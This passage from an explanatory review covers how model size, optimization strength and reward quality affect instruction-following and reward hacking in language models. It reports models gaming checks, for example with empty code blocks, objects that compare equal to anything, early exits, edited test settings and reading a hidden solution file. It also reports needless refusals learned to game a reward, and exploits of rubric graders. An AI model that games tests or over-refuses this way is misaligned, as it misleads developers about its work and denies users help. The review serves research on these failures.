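Other instructions are impossible to follow together. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22. Models obeyed about 96% of instructions when given only one, but when given 20 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. However, 15 of the 231 possible pairs were contradictory, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of 20 contains about 12 of those pairs on average, so no model could have obeyed everything.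 Of the remaining pairs, about 12% failed together more often than expected from their separate success rates.

The effect of model size is uncertain. In Vasileva's test, Llama 3.1 followed 46.4% of instructions with 405 billion parameters and 44.6% with 70 billion. Size seems to matter more for memory within a single run. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and reported the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated, and it depended significantly on a model's size but not on how much text the model could take in.

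Anand and Chattaraj also had a language model rewrite each set of 20 instructions as an organized checklist. The smallest model in each of the three companies' families gained more from this than the largest. For example, Claude Haiku gained 9 points while Claude Opus lost 2. Larger models may organize a crowded prompt better without help, but the companies don't publish the models' sizes, and the models probably also differ in training.

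Models can also pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Vasileva required code blocks in some answers, and 82% of the answers that passed this check used empty blocks. This figure combines short and long lists of instructions, so it doesn't show that a heavier load caused the neglect.

### Limits and charges on length

Reasoning, checking and explanation all use tokens, so a limit on the length of an answer makes them share a budget, like the $B$ in Wang and Huang's model. A length penalty instead subtracts something from the reward for each token. Suppose training rewards activity $i$ with weight $v_i$, and $n_i$ tokens produce quality $g(n_i)$. If each token costs $\beta$ and the limit has a shadow price of $\mu$, the best allocation satisfies

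$$v_i\, g'(n_i) = \beta + \mu$$

The charge $\beta$ resembles effort cost more closely than the limit does, because it applies even when the length is well below the limit. But a constant charge does not make tasks compete. If the limit binds, a larger reward for checking raises $\mu$ and leaves fewer tokens for explanation, but it does not change $\beta$. Tasks do compete if the charge per token rises with total length, because a longer check then raises the charge on each token of explanation.

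The table shows an example in which quality grows with the square root of the tokens spent. Checking and explanation start with equal rewards and 500 tokens each, and then the developer doubles the reward for checking.

| Restriction | Tokens for checking | Tokens for explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,000 tokens | 800 | 200 |
| Constant charge per token | 2,000 | 500 |
| Charge per token proportional to total length | 1,086 | 271 |

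If explanation earns no reward, all three restrictions reduce it to zero. Under a constant charge, weakening the reward for checking would not restore explanation.

A limit can have this effect only if the model learns to work within it or is told about it in advance. Otherwise the limit cuts off whatever comes last. Vasileva found that some models spent so many tokens on reasoning that they ran out before finishing their answers. Raising the limit for Claude 4.7 Opus from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second.

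DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved with a larger token allowance. Each added instruction reduced its success rate per instruction to 73.0% of the previous level with the smaller allowance and to 87.7% with the larger one. At those rates, its success rate on each of eight instructions would be 11% and 40% of the single-instruction level, respectively. The model's parameters did not change, so much of the apparent competition between instructions came from the token limit.

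### Agents with an explicit cost of acting

Researchers can also give a model an effort cost by writing one into the rules of a game. Malenfant (2026) did this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, where each agent chooses from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. If that agent checks, the game deducts $k$ from its score, and it gives up a simple question of its own worth 0.35 points. It can then warn the agent at risk.

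In the experiment that isolates this incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the share $\alpha$ of the team's reward that went to the model. Investigating then earned the model $\alpha$ and cost it $0.35 + k$, so a model interested only in its own score should investigate when

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

With a charge of 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated when it would lose 0.05 points overall by doing so, and always did when it would gain 0.05. Across nine values of $k$, its switching point differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra followed the threshold nearly as closely.

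Claude Fable 5 investigated in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own score, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some explanations, it acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the other agent. Opus investigated in 46.3% of such cases, mostly at shares below those near its threshold. In the full, unscripted game, Fable's rate of investigating fell from 55.6% with no charge to zero with a charge of 0.40. A stated charge therefore affects what these models do, but not always as it would affect a self-interested worker.

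Most of the cost in this game is an opportunity cost. At a charge of 0.10, the model gives up 0.45 points by investigating, 0.35 of which it would have earned by answering the question instead. The two actions compete because the rules allow only one of them. A larger network would lose the same points, and these losses would disappear if Malenfant changed the scoring.

Optimizing a prompt for the overall score could nearly eliminate investigating. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompt for Muse Spark 1.1, with a score that rewarded safe choices and penalized investigating. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of investigating fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the model could score best by avoiding that option without investigating. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant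 removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

### Spending more computation on each answer

A developer can relax many run-time limits without adding parameters. Vasileva tried raising the token limit, having models correct their own answers, and giving them five attempts. Self-correction and extra attempts each typically let a model handle one or two more instructions. Asking models to plan first did not help. Anand and Chattaraj's rewritten prompts raised GPT-5-mini's success by 11 points on average for sets of 8 to 20 instructions. Kutomanov cites work by Mittal in which repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

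A developer can also run several copies of a model at once, each on a different task. Every copy keeps the benefits of shared representations, and activity in one cannot interfere with activity in another, but this takes more computation. A person has only one brain, so if Musslick and Cohen are right, people have to do the tasks one at a time or practise long enough to develop separate representations for them.

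More computation does not help with contradictory instructions, and it may not undo the effects of a length penalty in training. A model penalized for every token of explanation may keep giving short answers after the developer removes the length limit, because that tendency is now in its parameters.

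## How do model size and optimization strength affect reward hacking?

Developers rarely make a model larger and change nothing else. They usually train it for longer too, and often improve its reward. If the new model hacks its reward more or less than the old one did, any of three quantities could be the cause:

- the size of the model being trained
- optimization strength, or how far training or selection pushes the model toward higher proxy reward
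- the quality of the reward, or how closely the proxy follows what the designer wants across the outputs the model can produce

When a second network computes the reward, making that network larger doesn't reliably improve the reward. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other hacked. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of hack.

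### Harm without a shortage of room

The simplest way to optimize a proxy reward is best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so one skill can't take capacity from another. But strong selection, with a large $n$, can produce worse answers than weak selection.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. The answer with the top score probably has high quality, but it probably also has a large error in its favour. If both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

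$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

When quality and scoring error have equal variances, only half of any gain in score reflects a gain in quality, on average. Expected quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind make optimization less beneficial than it appears but not harmful.

Quality falls only if the proxy is badly wrong about some of its highest-scoring answers. Suppose the proxy measures quality exactly, except that one answer in a thousand contains a trick that gives it a higher score than any honest answer. Honest answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and answers with the trick have a quality of −3.

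| Answers to choose from | KL divergence from the unselected model | Chance of selecting the trick | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −0.71 |

This proxy judges 99.9% of answers correctly. Using it to choose among 100 answers works well, but using it to choose among 1,000 gives worse results than not choosing at all. A larger model would have the same problem unless it produced the trick less often.

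Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-$n$ and some related methods, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise and then fall, as it does here, but it can also fall and then rise, only rise, or only fall.

Sometimes the highest-scoring behaviour is incompatible with the true aim. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks to control cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true aim was a short average journey, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged the cars into traffic, while large ones stopped them on the ramp.

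To see why stopping raises the reward, suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the ramp car stays put and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.6, although one car never arrives. A network of any size could learn either manoeuvre, but the car can do only one of them. More parameters can't remove this trade-off because it comes from the environment, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

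### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes as optimization gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and optimized language models against these proxies.

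Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The change in true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In both formulas, true reward rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For instance, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ gains the most at a KL divergence of 4 and has lost the whole gain by 16. Halving $\beta$ doubles the largest possible gain and moves the peak to 16.

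Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them for longer before true reward fell. More training data for the proxy generally helped too. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get a similar result, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization strength between methods.

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model being trained, but tested only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The larger model was therefore about as prone as the smaller one to exploit the proxy at a given KL divergence. Its KL divergence increased less over the same number of training steps, so comparing the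 models at equal steps could have made the larger one look safer.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In that study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

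The highway experiment was one of nine that Pan and colleagues ran with flawed rewards, in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They increased the networks' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell abruptly because networks above a certain size behaved differently. A developer who watched true reward improve in small networks would have had little warning of the drop.

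In other cases, increasing model size did no harm. In one video game, the reward encouraged a plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true aim was a high score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also raised their scores.

Pan and colleagues counted network size, training time, finer control and better observations as forms of "optimization power". In the video game, they varied training time while keeping network size fixed. Longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it. If limited capacity had been the main problem, we would expect larger networks to lose less true reward, but they lost more.

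### How much optimization can the data support?

Reward models learn from comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can improve a model. They proved that the average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

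Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The second limit comes from the number of answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. Once the allowed KL divergence $K$ exceeds $\log N$, increasing it no longer raises the bound, so its shadow price is zero. The KL divergence worth using therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises that KL divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 and the largest possible gain by 37%.

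Model size does not appear in this bound, so even a model with unlimited capacity could not exceed it. In the proof that a model can come close to the bound, the proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected true reward, and the gain levels off. A shortage of data alone therefore doesn't explain why true reward falls, because the proxy must also overrate some answers.

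Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, but $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a single model without training it. The theory also assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalize between similar answers.

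### Do larger models hack more?

Three experiments from 2026 trained models of several sizes against a flawed reward, and each found a different effect of size.

| Task and reward | Parameters (billions) | Hacking at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures, outcome-only reward | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1%, 18.3% |
| Programming, incomplete tests | 1.5, 7, 14 | 8%, 48%, 65% |
| Medical questions, weak grader | 7, 14, 32 | About 39% at first and 25 points higher by the end, at every size |

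The percentages measure different things, so only the trends are comparable.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with pictures. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The outcome-only reward depended mainly on whether a model refused, not on what its answers said. A larger model then judged the results, counting needless refusals and generic answers as hacking.

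Reward hacking fell by more than half as model size increased from 2 to 32 billion parameters. But the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers below those the model gave before reinforcement learning. The largest model's average rating fell by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.98 for the smallest. The reward gave no credit for a good answer and deducted 0.01 per word, so quality seems to have fallen because the reward didn't measure it, and increasing model size only partly reduced the decline.

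When Yao and colleagues also rewarded overlap with the words of a reference answer, average quality rose at every model size. Hacking fell with size, from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion. With the outcome-only reward, the largest model's average quality fell, so improving the reward helped average quality more than using a model 16 times larger.

In the programming experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass without solving the task by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting early, or changing the test settings. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the tests in the incomplete set and less than 10% of those in the complete set.

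Hacking was rare in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, common in the one with 7 billion and more common in the one with 14 billion, although all three had the same training budget. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Three sizes are too few to show exactly where hacking begins, but models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all hacked in 45% to 50% of cases.

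Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. To measure exploitation, they took the criteria that this grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. On medical questions with a weak grader, this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

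A stronger grader made much more difference than size did. It kept the share between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend. Even then, judges who used the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the lists mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so better grading could not protect qualities that the lists left out.

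### Why the results differ

One explanation is that some exploits take more skill than others. Writing an object that compares as equal to anything takes some knowledge of programming, and the smallest model in that experiment rarely managed it. Beigi and colleagues questioned their 14-billion-parameter model throughout training. It could judge whether a solution was correct from around step 27, predict whether the flawed tests would accept it from around step 47, and explain how an exploit worked from around step 103. It began hacking frequently only at around step 164.

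*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) directly varied how hard an exploit was to find. Models played the word game Wordle while a file containing the solution was somewhere on the computer. They used the file less often the better it was hidden. Two of the five models always cheated when the file was in plain view and never did at any harder level.

By contrast, a model needs almost no skill to refuse a question, or to exploit a grader that accepts answers with only one of two required elements. Accepting such answers was the most common error in the rubric experiment. A larger model gains no special advantage from exploits like these.

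Larger models may also be better able to earn the reward without hacking it. In the picture experiment, 36% of the training questions, excluding ambiguous cases, were labeled "risky". Refusing a risky question gained 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question gained 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that can't distinguish risky from harmless questions averages +0.12 by always refusing and −0.12 by always answering, while a model that distinguishes them perfectly can average 2.04. Always refusing is therefore the best policy only for a model that is poor at recognizing risky questions, which would explain why larger models refused unnecessarily less often.

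The programming problems were hard enough that the pass rate on the complete tests never exceeded 49%, so there was much more to gain from cheating. An exploit may also be easier to learn than the skill it replaces. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training on a fifth of the data sped up reward hacking, and suggests that the same grading error can work on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. Such an exploit would take up little of a network's capacity, so a small network might have room for it but not for the honest skill.

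If both explanations are right, hacking on a given task could rise with model size as models become able to find the exploit, then fall once they can easily do the task honestly. None of these experiments covers enough model sizes on one task to check this.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, across 325 runs. They recorded the step at which at least half of a model's attempts were first hacks. How soon a model reached that step depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach it sooner.

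Deng and colleagues then fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. The simulator used only the larger model's starting behaviour and planned training settings to predict the typical step at which hacking would take over, and its average error was 11%. In this case, size seems to have affected hacking largely through each model's starting behaviour. An experiment that uses the same settings at every size may therefore measure how well those settings suit each model. Yao and colleagues, for example, used the same learning rate and penalty on change for all four sizes.

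### The KL penalty as a cost of change

Developers often limit optimization by charging the model for moving away from its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which can be written for a single question as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

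where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model, $r(y)$ is the proxy reward for answer $y$, and $\kappa$ is the charge per unit of KL divergence. If the model can adjust the probability of every answer freely, the best solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

Like effort cost, this penalty keeps even a small reward from making unlimited change optimal. But the designer chooses it, and it is zero at the model's starting behaviour rather than at zero work. It also doesn't necessarily make tasks compete. If two behaviours are independent in the starting model and the reward is the sum of their separate values, their KL divergences also add. Changing one then doesn't affect the marginal cost of changing the other, so the cross-partial $C_{12}$ is zero.

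A fixed limit on total KL divergence makes rewarded behaviours compete. Suppose a model initially checks its work in half of its answers and, independently, explains its work in half. Training then rewards both behaviours equally, and a KL penalty coefficient of $\kappa = 0.705$ leads to a total KL divergence of 0.4. The table shows what happens when the developer doubles the reward for checking and keeps either $\kappa$ or the total KL divergence fixed.

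| Training | Answers with checking | Answers with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 81% | 81% |
| Double reward for checking, same charge | 94% | 81% |
| Double reward for checking, same limit on KL divergence | 87% | 72% |

If explanation earned no reward, it would stay at 50% under both the KL penalty and the KL limit, but would fall to zero under a limit on answer length. The KL penalty therefore protects unrewarded behaviour that the model already has, which is also why a similar penalty can reduce forgetting. This protection is weaker if the behaviours are linked. For example, if the starting model tends to leave out explanations when it checks its work, rewarding checking will also reduce explanation.

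The penalty applies equally to useful changes and exploits. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point more than any honest answer, and all honest answers earn the same. If the starting model uses the exploit in one of every thousand answers, training with $\kappa = 0.1$ raises its use to 96%, while $\kappa = 0.2$ limits it to 13%. But if a more capable model starts by using the exploit in one of every hundred answers, its use rises to 60% with the same $\kappa = 0.2$. A fixed penalty therefore doesn't protect models of different sizes equally.

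In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, true reward was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this could depend on the training settings. The penalty weakened optimization but did not correct the reward.

### Different predictions

Limited capacity and proxy optimization are explanations that predict different results even if the quality of the reward stays the same. In the table, optimization strength means the KL divergence from the starting model.

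| Change | If lack of room causes the problem | If proxy optimization causes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same optimization | Rewarded tasks compete less, so neglect fades | Hacking can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily the model finds exploits and earns the reward honestly |
| Same model, stronger optimization | Neglect grows if the network is full, but not if it has room to spare | True reward can rise at first, then falls if the proxy overrates some outputs |
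| Larger model, stronger optimization | Neglect fades if room grows faster than the rewarded tasks need it | Hacking can worsen however much room the model has |
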